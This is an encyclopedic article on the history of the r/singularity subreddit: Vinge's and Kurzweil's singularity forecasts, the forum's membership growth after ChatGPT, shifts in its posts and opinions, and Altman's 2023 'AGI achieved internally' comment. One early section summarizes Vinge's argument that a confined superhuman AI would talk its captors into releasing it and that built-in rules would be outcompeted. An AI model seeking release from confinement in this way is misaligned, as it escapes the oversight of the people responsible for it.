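# r/singularity: how a small futurist subreddit became a mass forum on AI

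## The singularity idea and the subreddit's small years, 2008 to 2022

r/singularity is a forum on Reddit, an American social news and discussion website. Its subject is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. The forum dates from 28 January 2008. For most of its history it was a small place where futurists discussed superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field), much longer lives, and the merging of people with machines. It had roughly 130,000 members at the end of 2021 and about four million in November 2026. Most of them joined in 2023 and 2024, after the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

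Reddit consists of many thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and a name that begins with r/. Users post links, pictures or text, and other users comment underneath. When someone joins a subreddit as a member, or subscriber, Reddit mixes its posts into their home feed, the page that opens when they log in. Joining is free and lasts until the member leaves, so a member count includes people who stopped reading years ago. Users can vote each post and comment up or down, and Reddit's ranking favours posts that gather upvotes while they are new. A very popular post also reaches site-wide pages, where people who never joined the subreddit can see it and vote on it. Volunteers called moderators write the rules, remove posts and ban users. The first moderator is the person who created the subreddit, who can then appoint others. The posts a reader sees on a given day therefore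 depend a good deal on who is voting, within limits that the moderators set.

### Vinge's argument and Kurzweil's

The forum took its name from an idea that two authors did most to spread. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that people would soon have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways such an intelligence could arise. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network and its users might together become a superhuman intelligence. Interfaces between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first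 three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge was willing to give dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge's argument that a clever machine could bring about the end of an era rests on a feedback loop described by the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine, which can design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speed would be ahead of people by roughly as much as people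 are ahead of animals. Vinge also cited a conversation from the 1950s in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, while he himself considered superhuman intellect the essential part.

Much of the paper concerns what could go wrong. Vinge did not think governments could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. Vinge also did not expect confinement to work. A person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, given years of subjective time, come up with helpful advice that led to release. Strict rules built into the machine would fail because they would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals,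 which competition would favour. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, but not as the most frightening one. Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for work on text and speech recognition, describes the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, technologies, like other products of evolution, improve exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount. People miss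 this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. In Kurzweil's illustration, lily pads that cover less than one percent of a lake seem harmless, but seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, are enough to cover all of it.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly every decade, it ends the century 1,024 times higher than it began, and the total is a little under 15,000 years' worth of progress, which is the same order of magnitude as his figure. The calculation assumes that "progress" is a quantity that can be measured and can double in this way, which is open to question.

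The book gives two dates that later discussion often confuses. The earlier is for human-level machines. In a question-and-answer text about the book, Kurzweil put the computing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected supercomputers to reach around 2010 and a $1,000 machine by 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain with scanners whose resolution was doubling roughly every year. With both, he predicted, a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a person. Kurzweil had already bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) set out the terms. The stake was $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an article critical of such forecasts.

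The later date, 2045, is for the singularity itself. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the calculation from the book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times as much, so one year's new machines perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
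- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ (10¹⁶ for each brain, times roughly 10¹⁰ people). Kurzweil did not regard this parity as a deep enough change to count as the singularity.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new machines then perform about 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

AI Impacts objected that the argument doesn't explain why a factor of a billion should mark the break when parity does not. The billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. The group also noted that Kurzweil argued software would improve quickly but didn't measure how quickly, so it could arrive well after the hardware. Because of these serious gaps, 2045 is less exact than it looks. Kurzweil nonetheless kept the date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

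Vinge and Kurzweil agree on the feedback loop, and both compare the singularity to a horizon that is hard to see beyond, but they disagree about how hard it is. Vinge wrote that "our models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. Kurzweil found it difficult but not impossible to look past the horizon. He compared forecasting technology to thermodynamics, which predicts the behaviour of a whole gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He held that one can similarly predict how powerful computers in general will be, but not which company or design will win.

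Kurzweil and Vinge also expected different things for people. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines. Microscopic robots in the blood and brain would repair the body and extend the mind, people would live as long as they wanted to, and the machines would count as human "even if they are not biological". Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would not be a human tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Vinge also recommended research on amplifying human intelligence and Kurzweil also warned that terrorists could engineer a virus. But readers who came to the subject through Kurzweil, who offered a timetable and a promise of longer life, had less to worry about than those who came through Vinge.

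Vinge and Kurzweil gave similar dates for advanced machine intelligence but differed on how quickly change would follow. Vinge's window for the first superhuman intelligence ended in 2030, a year after Kurzweil's date for a human-level machine. Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, while Kurzweil put the singularity sixteen years after the human-level machine.

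### The founding and the statement of purpose

r/singularity was created on 28 January 2008, according to *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a Drexel University study of attitudes to AI on Reddit. r/AGI was created the same day. It is a forum on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Of the 39 subreddits the study examined, only r/programming and r/technology are older, and neither is specifically about AI. r/Futurology, which covers the future more broadly, followed on 12 December 2011. r/ControlProblem, on how people could keep control of a superintelligent machine, dates from 29 August 2015.

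Reddit also began letting users create subreddits in January 2008. In *26th January 2008*, a blog entry, the programmer Simon Willison (2008) described the feature as a trial, and Ruby Inside's *Ruby Gets Its Own Reddit* reported that Reddit had opened it to "some users" in the past week. Someone with access therefore created r/singularity within days of the feature's opening, at about the time when programmers were creating forums for their favourite tools. The creator's identity is not established. The shared date of r/singularity and r/AGI suggests, but does not prove, that one person may have created both.

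The nearest thing r/singularity has to a founding statement is its sidebar, a column of text beside the posts where moderators describe the subreddit. The wording discussed here is from spring 2024, and how much of it goes back to 2008 is uncertain. The moderators commit the forum to an "intelligent understanding" of the moment when AI becomes more intelligent than people and radically changes civilization. They credit von Neumann with first using the term "singularity" and Vinge with making it popular, and they give Kurzweil's forecast of around 2045 and Vinge's of some time before 2030. They also mention the intelligence explosion, without naming Good. Their definition includes a future course of history that may be unpredictable or even unfathomable, which makes it closer to Vinge's than to Kurzweil's.

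The sidebar also states that the community expects superintelligence in the near future, and that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity". This is very nearly the usual definition of singularitarianism, the view that superintelligence is likely to come fairly soon and that people should act deliberately to make it turn out well. Kurzweil used "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life. Someone can fit his definition and simply wait, whereas the sidebar's version assumes that a good outcome is not guaranteed. Vinge had said something similar, that people could not prevent the singularity but were free to set its initial conditions.

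### The community on the eve of ChatGPT

Members customarily posted predictions for the coming year. In the second half of November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, one member started a thread on predictions for 2023, admitting that it was a little early. (The approximate date is inferred from a reply about Meta's withdrawal of Galactica, a language model that had been public for three days.) The member, a nurse in a trauma unit, had followed the idea of the singularity since 2014 and hoped one day to exist as an uploaded mind, a copy of a brain's contents running on a computer. Later in the thread, the nurse added that it was still sensible to save for retirement and to live as if none of this would happen.

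The replies were mostly about AI. The top comment, with 102 votes, was a guess that GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, would be the biggest thing of the year. Two other predictions got 56 votes each: that programs that turn text into video or three-dimensional models would improve greatly, and that image generators would finally learn to draw hands. Some members posted long numbered lists that included self-driving taxis, cultured meat, virtual-reality headsets and quantum computers. Ageing research and robot companions came up repeatedly. A joke that AGI would surprise everyone by arriving on 1 January 2023 got 25 votes.

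Another thread from the same month, on when members expected the singularity, dealt more with daily life. Several people assumed that automation would remove most jobs, and they argued about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. One thought that voters of all ages would support it once the jobs were gone, while another could not imagine older Americans ever agreeing. Vinge had already named technological unemployment as an early symptom of the approaching singularity. Members also discussed "full-dive" virtual reality, a simulation fed directly into the brain, which one member called the main appeal for many people in the forum.

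Timelines in r/singularity began to shorten before ChatGPT was released, and before most of the present members joined. One member, who had long doubted that AGI was possible, had accepted the idea a couple of years earlier, when 2045 sounded far enough away to be plausible. After the events of 2022, this member expected AGI by 2030. Another had thought three years earlier that 2040 was possible and now said 2033. A third had begun the year believing that the singularity was 30 or 40 years off, and now expected AGI between 2025 and 2027. In the thread on 2023, a member who put AGI "surely by 2030" hoped to bring the date forward again within the year. Those who explained the change pointed to the pace of recent progress in AI, often citing image generators.

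How far it had gone is harder to say, because these remarks come from a few people who chose to answer and do not give the average opinion of the membership. Members also moved freely between AGI and the singularity, which Kurzweil had placed sixteen years apart. Someone who went from 2045 to "AGI by 2030" had in a sense only switched from Kurzweil's date for the singularity to his date for AGI, and was not ahead of his schedule.

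Doubters also took part, and voters did not always downvote them. One comment, which received 24 votes, predicted that 2023 would be much like 2022 for the average person, although the next two decades would bring great change. In a comment that received three votes, another member wrote that language models only repeat their training data statistically and that AGI was a long way off. A prediction that things would stay pretty much the same ended at minus four. In the other thread, someone replied to a forecast of four years at most that a debit card with five years left would probably expire first.

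## How membership rose to four million

The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, has the longest record of r/singularity's growth. Its entry, *About r/singularity*, lists the members gained in each calendar year. The running totals below are sums of those gains.

| Year | Members gained | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2014 to 2017 | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| 2018 | 8,000 | 37,000 |
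| 2019 | 17,000 | 54,000 |
| 2020 | 33,000 | 87,000 |
| 2021 | 42,000 | 129,000 |
| 2022 | no entry | |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 1.73 million |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 3.53 million |
| 2025 | 342,000 | 3.87 million |
| 2026, to November | 223,000 | 4.09 million |

The gains are presumably net of departures, including members who moved to the rival forum r/accelerate. On these figures, the subreddit passed 100,000 members only in 2021, thirteen years after its creation. About 3.4 million of its four million members joined in 2023 and 2024. Growth has since slowed considerably, although the subreddit still gained more members in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all the years through 2021.

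### Checking the yearly figures

The series lacks an entry for 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The first entry, for 2013, is larger than any of the next four, so it may include everyone who had joined since 2008. The Hive Index credits its data to the Reddit analysis tool GummySearch, which closed on 30 November 2025, according to the marketing website Create and Grow. The monthly gains continue to November 2026, and the source of the later ones is unclear.

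The table's totals are close to two dated counts. The subreddit's sidebar showed 2,264,966 members in late April 2024, an approximate date based on news in the posts beside it. If members joined at an even pace during 2024, the table implies about 2.3 million at that point, which is within two percent of the sidebar count. *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from the Reddit monitoring service Notifier, lists 3,809,357 members and dates from 9 January 2026 at the latest. Its count is about 60,000 below the table's total for the end of 2025. Adding the gains for 2026 to Notifier's count gives 4.03 million, close to the 4.0 million that the Hive Index reports for November.

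The yearly gains add up to slightly more, 4.09 million. Most of the excess probably comes from rounding, because the two largest entries could each be off by up to 50,000.

Growth in the missing year, 2022, can only be estimated roughly. *The Best AI Subreddits in 2023*, a guide by Kev on the website Aituts, lists r/singularity with 184,000 members. The guide is undated, but it treats ChatGPT's release as past and most of 2023 as still to come, so the count is probably from around New Year. It implies a gain of about 55,000 in 2022. The guide shows some carelessness, since it lists exactly 90,000 members for three subreddits and repeats the description of r/midjourney under r/ChatGPT, but 184,000 fits the trend of the preceding years. Including the 55,000 would bring the sum to 4.15 million, which rounding can only just explain, so the Hive Index's entry for 2023 may also cover 2022.

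### ChatGPT and other causes

Membership had been growing fast since 2019, before the surge that ChatGPT seems to explain. It rose 46 percent that year, 61 percent in 2020, 48 percent in 2021 and, based on Kev's count, about 43 percent in 2022. Kev wrote that some AI subreddits only months old "exploded" in 2022 as people looked for places to learn about generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or video). At that time, the most popular post in r/singularity's history was an animation made with an image generator.

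This earlier growth can't account for four million members, so something else must have happened in 2023. At 50 percent a year, a forum that began 2023 with 184,000 members would have had about 930,000 at the end of 2026.

If Kev's count is right, the surge in membership must have come during 2023, because the subreddit gained only about 55,000 members in all of 2022, including December, ChatGPT's first month. Monthly counts for the first half of 2023 are lacking, so it is impossible to say whether the surge began in January, while people were still discovering ChatGPT, or with the release of GPT-4 in March.

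Other AI forums also grew sharply in 2023. r/artificial, a general forum on AI, gained 26,000 members in 2021 and 491,000 in 2023, according to The Hive Index's *About r/artificial*. r/ArtificialInteligence (sic) went from 24,000 to 289,000, according to The Hive Index's *About r/ArtificialInteligence*. NDTV's *Reddit Recap 2023 Shows AI, Hamas-Israel Conflict, AITA As Most Popular Trends* (2023) lists AI among the most popular trends on Reddit as a whole. These forums had little in common except their subject, so the main reason they all grew was very likely public interest in AI, which ChatGPT did more than anything else to create.

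r/singularity's even larger gain in members in 2024 is harder to explain, since ChatGPT was no longer new. Interest in r/ChatGPT, a forum created the day after the chatbot's release, had already dipped in 2023. Sherwood News' *Subpar* reported that r/ChatGPT had 2.8 million members but was growing more slowly, and that comments had fallen to about half their April level. Google searches for "chatgpt" had also halved.

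The dip did not last, at least in membership. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) lists r/ChatGPT with 7.4 million members, so well over half of them joined after Sherwood News described the slowdown. Large AI forums could evidently keep growing after the first excitement had passed.

r/singularity grew much faster than r/artificial, although the two were almost the same size around New Year 2023, with 184,000 and 172,000 members on Kev's list. By the end of that year r/singularity had roughly 1.8 million members and r/artificial about 660,000. In 2024 r/artificial's yearly gain fell to 342,000, while r/singularity's rose. Both forums stood to benefit from ChatGPT, so ChatGPT alone doesn't explain the difference.

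Higher engagement may partly explain r/singularity's growth. Kev remarked that r/artificial, by contrast, did "not get very high engagement" for its size. Posts that quickly collect votes reach Reddit's site-wide pages, so a livelier forum would have attracted more newcomers from the same wave of interest. Single events, such as a comment that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left in r/singularity in 2023, may also have helped, but yearly totals are too coarse to show their effect.

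Reddit was also growing. It had 52 million daily users in 2020 and 70 million in 2023, according to Social Media Today, and Reddit reported 127 million for March 2026. Create and Grow attributes part of the rise to Google showing Reddit discussions more often in search results. But between 2020 and 2023, r/singularity's membership rose about twentyfold, while Reddit's daily users increased by only about a third. Reddit's growth can have mattered only if a disproportionate number of the new users joined r/singularity, for instance because Reddit suggested it to people who had shown an interest in technology. The number of members who joined through such suggestions is unknown.

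The slowdown after 2024 gives some indirect support to this idea. Members joined at a steady pace throughout 2024, about 140,000 a month up to late April and about 150,000 a month afterwards. In 2025 the average fell below 30,000 a month. Yet Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that posts about generative AI in the subreddits they studied were most numerous in April and May 2025, around the releases of the language models Llama 4 and Claude 4. r/artificial's yearly gain fell by 38 percent in 2025, while r/singularity's fell by 81 percent. Because r/singularity's growth had been steady and dropped so sharply during a busy period for AI news, the slowdown looks more like a change in how people found the subreddit than a loss of interest in its subject.

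The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT created a large audience for AI discussion and that Reddit's ranking and suggestions sent an unusually large share of it to r/singularity. This is inferred from a few membership totals, without direct evidence. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is much stronger than the evidence for Reddit's.

Later AI news seems to have played a smaller role. The subreddit gained between 14,000 and 22,000 members in most months from December 2025, when the available monthly figures begin. The exception was September 2026, when it gained 39,000, about a quarter of the gain in an ordinary month in 2024.

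### Members and posts

In August 2026, r/singularity had 3.9 million members, more than r/OpenAI (2.8 million), r/CharacterAI (2.6 million) and r/midjourney (1.8 million), according to The Hive Index's *29 Artificial Intelligence forum communities*. The directory does not list r/ChatGPT, which is much larger than r/singularity.

Membership is a poor guide to how much people post. Pessianzadeh and colleagues retrieved posts dated 30 November 2022 to 30 June 2025 from public archives of Reddit. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by those 944 days.

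| Subreddit | Posts | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | 402,353 | 426 |
| r/singularity | 77,729 | 82 |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 75,496 | 80 |
| r/artificial | 50,374 | 53 |
| r/Futurology | 41,684 | 44 |
| r/ControlProblem | 3,434 | 4 |

r/singularity had about half as many members as r/ChatGPT near the end of this period but only a fifth as many posts. The contrast with r/LocalLLaMA is greater still. That forum is for people who run language models on their own computers, and it opened in March 2023. It produced 70,812 posts, almost as many as r/singularity, although the 2025 table that gives r/ChatGPT 7.4 million members gives r/LocalLLaMA only 226,000. People who need help with software have a reason to post often, whereas someone who follows r/singularity for news can read it for years without posting anything.

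A raw total also includes posts that moderators removed or that hardly anybody noticed. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) excluded removed and deleted posts, posts by moderators, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. This left 137,154 posts over three years, an average of 125 a day, compared with 426 a day in the raw data for a slightly shorter period. If a similar proportion of r/singularity's 82 posts a day would be excluded, far fewer led to any discussion.

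Pessianzadeh and colleagues filtered their data more narrowly, because they wanted only posts on generative AI with some text in the body. They kept 9,111 of r/singularity's 77,729 posts, or 12 percent. The share of posts about AI may have been higher, because the filter removed links and pictures with empty bodies whatever their subject, as well as posts that used none of the study's keywords.

*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), a study of public opinion on AI, used Reddit's data interface to collect comments matching search terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "diffusion model". Its dataset contained 6,797 comments from r/singularity, 1,498 from r/Futurology and 853 from r/ChatGPT. These counts are weak evidence of which forum was busiest, because the dataset must be a small and uneven sample. r/ChatGPT alone received up to 5,800 comments in a single day in May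 2023, according to Sherwood News.

Membership rose roughly twentyfold between the end of 2022 and mid-2025. It's unclear whether posting kept pace, because comparable post counts from before ChatGPT aren't available. If it did, the forum would have had only a few posts a day at the end of 2022.

A rising member count also does not show that people liked what they found. ARRG's *How Reddit Grows*, a page on the University of Alabama's website, argues that if a subreddit's content got worse, people would unsubscribe and its subscriber count would fall. But dissatisfied members may not bother to leave, and during a surge newcomers can easily outnumber those who do.

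### From members to visitors

Reddit gave a similar reason when it stopped showing member counts on subreddit pages in September 2025, explaining that subscribers "were often a measure of a subreddit's age and not current activity" (Tubefilter, 2025). It replaced them with two other numbers, visitors and contributions. Visitors is the number of different users who came in the past seven days, averaged over a rolling 28 days. Contributions is the number of posts and comments over the same period, excluding removed ones. Moderators can still see the subscriber total, according to Creator Handbook's *Reddit replaces subreddit subscriber counts with new engagement metrics*.

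An old subreddit's member count can include many people who no longer read it. This is less of a problem for r/singularity than for most old subreddits, because so few of its members joined before 2023. But by late 2026, even people who joined at the height of the surge had been members for two or three years, and may have lost interest long before.

The new weekly visitor numbers would help show how many of the four million still read the forum, but r/singularity's figures are not available. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* listed the twenty most visited subreddits as of 20 November 2025, leaving out those with adult content. r/singularity was not among them, so it must have had fewer visitors than the last, r/news, which had 4.7 million a week. That upper limit is not very informative for a forum with 3.8 million members. Visitors also need not be members, so even an exact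 figure would not show how many of the people who joined in 2023 and 2024 were still there.

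## How posts and opinions changed

As r/singularity grew, its posts moved from guesses about the distant future towards AI companies, their new models and their leaders. Jokes also seem to have become more common. The evidence is three small samples gathered on different dates and in different ways, so it can suggest the direction of the change but not its size.

### Posts at three dates

The earliest sample is a handful of archived threads. In November 2022 members predicted when AGI would arrive and argued about basic income and simulated worlds. In a thread from about March 2023 members were still debating a broad question, whether large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) bring the singularity any closer. One member thought not, and compared the idea to calling chemical rockets a step towards intergalactic travel. Another called ChatGPT a very poor language model, "badly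 tangled in its own rules", and complained that asking it for the date broke it completely. All of these threads are discussions, so they can't show how many links, pictures or jokes members posted.

The second sample lists 22 posts from about 21 hours in late April 2024. It is probably incomplete, since the forum averaged about 82 posts a day. In a rough sort by subject, eight posts are about companies, products or well-known people in the industry. Of these, two quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, one announces a partnership between OpenAI and the drug maker Moderna, and one reports that a Microsoft training video mentioned "GPT 4.5".

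Ten other posts speculated or argued about what AI would become. Members asked whether people should treat lifelike robots with moral respect, and whether AI might one day control the bodies of animals. In two posts, members rejected the claim that a system trained on human data can't become smarter than humans. One member hoped that AGI would sort through a lifetime of photographs, and added in the title, "and yes, I think this is singularity related". The remaining four posts included a research paper on running language models faster and a law protecting brain data. Speculation was still common in spring 2024, but it now appeared alongside company news.

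The third sample comes from The Hive Index, which counted 67 posts by flair (a label that shows a post's type) in November 2026. It found 31 labelled "AI", 11 "Discussion", 11 "Meme", 9 "Shitposting" (deliberately silly posts) and 5 "Video". If the labels are accurate, memes and shitposts made up 20 posts, or 30 percent.

The directory gives fifteen example titles, three for each flair. Six are about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was the subject of gossip that month. Others are about betting odds on which company would have the best AI model, an outage of Microsoft Outlook, and a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about how his company releases models. According to the title closest to the forum's founding subject, Anthropic expects a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, in knowledge work the following year. None of the fifteen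 is about life after the singularity, which members discussed at length in 2022.

Sixty-seven posts are fewer than the forum used to receive in a day, and The Hive Index does not explain how it chose them. If it picked popular posts, the sample reflects what voters liked more than what members wrote. The Huang story may also have inflated the share of jokes, since four of the six example titles under "Meme" and "Shitposting" mention him. At most three of the 22 posts in the April 2024 list look like jokes, but with samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

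Changes in the AI industry may also have contributed to the shift, along with the arrival of new members. In 2022 AGI was mostly a subject for speculation, but by 2026 several large companies were openly trying to build it and released new models every few months, so even the old members would probably have posted more company news. In the first half of 2023, speculation about AI and discussion of the companies building it already drew similar numbers of comments on Reddit. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* sorted comments on AI from across the site, a fifth of them from r/singularity, into topics. The largest was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments, and OpenAI and the AI industry came fourth with 1,112.

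### Altman's comment of September 2023

The best-known event in the forum's history began on the social network X, where an anonymous account called "Jimmy Apples" posted on 18 September 2023 that "AGI has been achieved internally", meaning inside OpenAI. Most people did not believe it, according to *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Some took it seriously because the account had correctly predicted GPT-4's release date and mentioned Gobi, an unreleased OpenAI model, months before the press did.

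The account was then deactivated, and someone started a thread on r/singularity about its disappearance. On 26 September Altman replied there with the same sentence, "AGI has been achieved internally". It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, as Cheung (2023) noted in *Sam Altman teases AGI*, an issue of the newsletter The Rundown AI.

Altman soon edited the comment to add that he was "just memeing", that readers had "no chill", and that AGI, when it came, would "not be announced with a reddit comment". DailyAI reported that many people on Reddit and X accused him of trolling. An OpenAI researcher, Will Depue, continued the joke with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips. The picture alluded to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity.

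The press reported the comment within a day or so. The website of the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV said Altman had made the claim "confidently", and mentioned the edit only afterwards. Cheung called it an odd time for such a joke, since rumours about OpenAI's unreleased models were already circulating. A couple of hours later, he noted, news broke that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of up to $90 billion, and he asked whether this was a coincidence.

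On 28 September, after the edit, Jorterder (2023) still maintained in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* that the leaker was a credible insider. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, where its score fell to minus six.

This is better evidence of Altman's reach than of the forum's. The same sentence had been public for eight days without attracting much attention, and it became news only when Altman, the head of OpenAI, repeated it. Either he followed r/singularity closely enough to find the thread, or somebody pointed him to it. Users of X were also watching the forum, and one of them posted the edited text on X the same day. The forum was already large by then, with more than 955,000 members around the middle of 2023.

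The thread itself is better evidence of the forum's appetite for rumour. It announced no product or research result, only that a leaker's account had gone, yet it started a discussion that Altman joined. It is not known how many members believed his comment before he edited it. The appetite for rumour was not limited to r/singularity. In January 2025 rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI went viral on X, and Altman again had to calm people down, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

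### What members thought of AI

The only measurement of opinion with separate results for r/singularity dates from early in the surge. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* covers comments written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023, including those of 2,674 people in r/singularity. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 classified each comment as positive, neutral or negative, and two researchers labelled 200 comments by hand to check it. The model scored 0.7 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy, so it made a fair number of mistakes.

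r/singularity came out on the positive side, together with r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence and the stock-trading forum r/wallstreetbets. r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial were among those on the negative side.

In the study's formula, a subreddit's positive figure is its share of all the positive comments collected, and its negative figure is its share of all the negative ones. If there were 5,000 positive and 10,000 negative comments in total, and r/singularity supplied 1,250 of the positive and 2,000 of the negative, its figures would be 25 and 20 percent. It would count as positive even though its negative comments outnumbered its positive ones. If the researchers applied the formula as stated, r/singularity was more favourable to AI than the other subreddits taken together, but most of its comments were not necessarily favourable.

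Later studies provide only background on opinion in r/singularity. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that 31 percent of posts about generative AI expressed trust and 26 percent expressed distrust, while most of the rest expressed neither. Only 4 percent of the posts studied came from r/singularity, so its members could have held quite different views without noticeably changing the overall percentages.

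Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, examined twenty subreddits about particular AI companies and their products. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 to 46 percent. For Anthropic, the share fell from 49 percent in late 2023 to 27 percent two years later. If r/singularity became more critical of OpenAI in these years, other parts of Reddit did too. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe a backlash when OpenAI replaced an older model with GPT-5, and a recovery with GPT-5.1. Some of the anger was about losing a model that people liked, so criticism of OpenAI did not necessarily reflect hostility to AI.

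The only evidence of how opinion changed inside r/singularity is people's impressions. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, complained that the forum had become sceptical of AI or even hostile to it. Some of them preferred r/accelerate, which Latin Times presented as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity. Convolutions, a commenter on LessWrong, also noticed a change but welcomed it. Writing apparently in early 2025, the commenter found r/singularity "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning more persuaded that advanced AI is dangerous.

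These accounts describe a decline in enthusiasm for speed, but possibly among different groups of members. An accelerationist can be annoyed both by people who think AI is overhyped and by people who fear it will soon be too powerful to control, but only the second group is worried about safety in the LessWrong commenter's sense. Neither view was new to r/singularity, which had doubters in 2022 and a sidebar calling for deliberate action. The number of people who held such views may have changed, but nobody appears to have counted them.

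By 2026 members often argued about evidence. *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, the Lurk Report newsletter's account of one month on r/singularity that spring, counted 26 posts on robots, which drew more than 48,000 upvotes and 8,700 comments. A robot that had beaten the human record for a half-marathon got the biggest reaction. But when Boston Dynamics showed its Atlas robot performing a trick, one member was tired of acrobatics and wanted the company to "show it doing laundry and folding clothes". Members also admired an AI-generated animation but pointed out that a bird in it mouthed another character's lines.

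Discussion of basic income had also moved beyond whether voters would accept it. In a thread about Altman's views, one member argued that it "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and that the public should own a share of the world's businesses. Many commenters in the thread distrusted AI executives. In another thread, members joked that Anthropic would account for all of the world's economic output within 21 months. The newsletter's author thought that the old quarrel between accelerationists and sceptics had become messier, with people disputing which benchmarks, demonstrations and experts to believe. His account is one reader's interpretation of a month's posts, based on comments he selected, but it suggests that the forum was neither uncritically enthusiastic about AI nor opposed to it.

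### Did growth make the forum worse?

A forum can become more critical of AI without becoming worse, so the complaint that r/singularity was better when it was small needs separate evidence. Members of many online communities make the same complaint. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) tested it on ten subreddits, including r/Books and r/NotTheOnion, that Reddit had made "defaults" in 2013 or 2014. Reddit automatically made new users members of default subreddits, which grew quickly as a result. r/NotTheOnion went from about 240,000 members to over three million in a year, an even steeper rise than r/singularity's in 2023.

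Reddit's administrators typically decided which subreddits became defaults, and this made the change useful as a natural experiment. When a forum grows by itself, whatever attracted the newcomers may also have changed its posts, and the two effects are hard to separate. Lin and colleagues assembled over 45 million comments and compared the year before each subreddit became a default with the following six months and the year after that. They made four measurements:

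- **Scores.** The average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about 0.35 points in the first six months, from a baseline of nearly 4.9. In the following year it was 0.3 points above the earlier level.
- **Complaints.** The share of comments containing phrases such as "stupid post" or "shitpost" fell slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2 percent.
- **Subject matter.** Software compared the mix of topics in each subreddit with that of Reddit as a whole. The subreddits did not become significantly more like the rest of the site.
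- **Attention.** As the number of active commenters rose, they crowded into a smaller proportion of the posts.

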